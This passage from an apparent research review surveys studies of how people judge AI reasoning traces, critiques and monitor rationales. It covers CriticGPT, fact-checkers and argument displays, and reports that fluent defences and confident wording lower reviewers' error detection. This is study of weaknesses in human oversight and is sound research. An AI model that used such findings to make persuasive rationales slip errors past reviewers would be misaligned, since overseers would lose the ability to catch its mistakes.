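For *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short description of a moral situation, the model's reasoning about it, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some reasoning traces were sound, while others left out a necessary step, contradicted themselves or invented a detail. Participants first answered whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

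| Reasoning trace | Participants who reported an error | Agreement, from 1 to 7 | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omitted step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

When a trace was sound, 15.5% of people still reported an error. An omission raised that rate by only 24 percentage points, compared with 54 for a contradiction. Some readers may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. But omissions were the most common error when Park and colleagues examined ordinary traces from six models that work with images and text.

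Trust closely followed agreement with the verdict (correlation 0.82). People who agreed more also reported fewer errors, but this correlation was weak (−0.29) and does not show that agreement makes people careless, since spotting an error is a good reason to disagree. The clearer result is that people who reported no error in a flawed trace trusted it almost as much as people trusted sound traces, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23. Those who reported an error in a flawed trace gave an average rating of 1.99.

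Confident wording, such as "definitely" and "it is evident that", lowered the share of people who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5%, without changing agreement or trust. The drop was largest for omissions. Both rates are well below the 58% average for the three kinds of flawed trace, so they appear to include reports of errors in sound traces. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report an error, whether or not the trace contained one.

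Detectors have trouble with omissions too. The six models found between 30% and 68% of the planted omissions. In a further test, detection rose to 90% with a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, but this also led to false reports on half of the sound traces.

### Reasoning traces and arguments for and against

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to ensure that participants could not check the answers themselves. They recruited 125 high school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

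One of the five groups of 25 saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a separately written explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer.

The researchers report precision and recall for each group. Here recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were right. Because half of the answers were right, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

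wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the answer alone, recall was 60.9% and precision was 53.3%, so people accepted about 53% of the wrong answers (60.9% × 0.467/0.533). The next table shows the results of the same calculation for each group.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap, in points | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
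| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 | 56.2% |
| Explanation for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' data poorly fit their conclusion that reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative". Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by about 2, as would be expected if they were informative. Another table, with slightly different figures, shows no rise for wrong answers. People shown traces also made as many correct judgements as those shown arguments for and against. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 41.9% with traces and 47.3% with the answer alone, although the paper states that traces increased it. The conclusion fits the separately written explanation better, since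 that raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points, though it also raised acceptance of right ones by 14.

Participants judged answers more accurately when they found the trace unhelpful for understanding how the model reached its answer. In those cases, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. People may have taken a confusing trace as a warning, while a clear one encouraged them to accept the answer whether or not it was correct.

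People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. Compared with the trace group, they accepted 8 fewer wrong answers in every 100, but also 8 fewer right ones. The arguments made people more cautious, but no better than the trace group at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. That caution helps when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

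DeepSeek V3, a general-purpose model, wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer, right or wrong, so an argument against an answer did not mean the model had found an error in it. For one correct solution to an integral, the argument against it listed mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one-half, but did not identify any in the solution. Text like this can raise doubt about any answer. A monitor's rationale has to name a particular error, so the experiment tested a much weaker form of challenge than a monitor would present.

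With 25 people per group, all of these differences are uncertain. Each group made about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. If the judgements were independent, the 95% margin on a difference between two groups would be about 14 points either way. The drop in accepted errors from 53% to 47% would then be compatible with anything from a drop of about 21 points to a rise of about 8. The margin around the 15-point rise for right answers with traces would just exclude zero. The real margins are wider, because each person judged several answers and four of the eight problems were the same for everyone. The researchers report no significance tests for these comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 53% to 47%, a study would need more than 900 judgements of wrong answers per group, or at least 230 people judging four each.

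A larger experiment also suggests that arguments on both sides make people more cautious. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered four hard questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, with help from GPT-3.5. They knew that the model was usually right, and it was right on three of the four. Half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other half did, and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that second comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, which was not a significant improvement. The model alone scored 75%.

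### CriticGPT and the people who worked with it

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to review code written by ChatGPT. The reasons CriticGPT gives are all objections. It quotes a passage from the code and comments on what is wrong with it, much as a monitor flags a step and gives a rationale.

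To get training data, OpenAI paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT. For each bug, the contractor described it as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. The contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they already knew what a good critique should find. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly.

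A final step made the critiques longer without making them much less reliable. For each program, the system generated 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest total:

total = predicted quality + bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus favours critiques that raise more points. Such critiques catch more bugs but also contain more invented ones.

The researchers then compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. Some contractors worked alone, while others started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. Contractors who did not know who had written each critique separately rated it for completeness and for invented or trivial faults.

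| Reviewer | Completeness | Invented or trivial faults |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Much higher | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

People with the critic therefore found more faults than people without it, and they removed some of its false objections. They also kept others, since their critiques contained more invented or trivial faults than those of contractors working alone. A monitor's rationale carries the same risk, because a false challenge can persuade a reviewer just as a false defence can. The set-up may have exaggerated this risk, because keeping a comment already on the page takes no effort.

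All of the code in this comparison contained a known bug, so the results do not show how often a false critique would make someone reject sound code. In another test, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples, most of them not code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT objected to an answer, contractors who saw the objection agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of the supposedly flawless answers. CriticGPT probably found errors that the first contractors had missed. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out, and some contractors may have accepted a false objection.

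### Later studies of assisted review

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested an assistant that resembles a monitor more closely than Theta does. Their AI fact-checker searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim in a sentence and gives a verdict. The sentences came from Gemini, so the fact-checker's reasons could challenge the text as well as defend it. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident and was right only 60.5% of the time. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of its output or none.

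People who saw only the search results and quotations judged 79.3% of sentences correctly when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, and the difference was not significant. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than with no help. Showing one full case for the sentence and another against it had no significant effect either way.

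The quotations therefore informed people, while the reasoning and verdict together mostly persuaded them. However, Jain and colleagues' accuracy figures combine cases where the fact-checker wrongly challenged a true sentence with cases where it wrongly defended a false one, so they do not show whether people resist one kind of mistake better than the other.

In a later round, when people from the same pool had more experience, the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence score lowered accuracy. Without help, they judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round.

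Two studies from 2026 gave people several possible answers, with an argument for each. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model got right and a non-significant 5.3 points on those it got wrong.

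Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a worse result with 416 raters and 3,957 items, including tests of deception and of dangerous plans by AI agents. The help was up to three answers from a Claude Sonnet model, shown in random order with a short reason for each. On items the model got wrong on its own, the majority answer of three raters was correct 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. On items the model got right, help raised accuracy by 7.3 points. The researchers describe these comparisons as observational, so the help may not account for the whole drop.

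When the model ranked a wrong answer first but the right one was also on the screen, raters who chose a listed answer picked the right one only 11% of the time on a dataset about lying and 16% on another about values. Shi and colleagues had hidden the ranking, so the raters were not simply following it. They probably found the wrong answer or its defence more convincing. Showing reviewers a defence of every answer therefore does not replace pointing out what is wrong with one of them.

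*ExCritique* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. In a controlled study, people using an interactive display designed for finding problems in AI-written explanations found more problematic examples than people using a baseline tool. However, finding more bad explanations may not lead people to make better decisions about answers.

### Reasons that make checking cheaper

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer. On this view, an eloquent reason adds nothing if the reviewer still has just as much checking to do.

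The time a check takes affects how likely an error must be for checking to be worthwhile. Suppose a missed error would create 20 minutes of extra work for a reviewer, and checking the answer takes 4 minutes. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 4/20, or 20%. If a quotation beside the claim cuts the check to 30 seconds, the threshold falls to 2.5%. A fluent defence makes an error seem less likely but leaves the check at 4 minutes, so the reviewer has less reason to look. A rationale with a quotation makes an error seem more likely and shortens the check.

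Much of the evidence fits this view. Quotations helped inexperienced fact-checkers without misleading them, and people accepted wrong answers less often when they could see contradictions on the page. Xu and colleagues found that suggested answers helped most when they reduced the work of checking, for example by narrowing a long text to one hypothesis. The view may also explain why quotations stopped helping experienced people, who had perhaps learned to find the evidence quickly themselves.

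The results from Palod and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the view that reasons only persuade reviewers. Participants who said they could not solve a problem judged 46.7% of answers correctly when shown the answer alone and 58.9% when also shown the reasoning trace. Those who said they knew the answer did best without any reasons, at 80.0%. If these differences are real, reasons were most useful to the people least able to verify them, who may have relied on signs such as hesitation or confusion in the trace. The subgroups are even smaller than the groups of 25, so this is only weak evidence against that view.

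Making answers easy to check is also not enough by itself. On tedious tasks, Xu and colleagues found that people sometimes adopted a wrong suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Most of the participants who saw Theta's sources never opened one, although it took only a single click. This is another reason to print the relevant passage next to the flag instead of linking to it.
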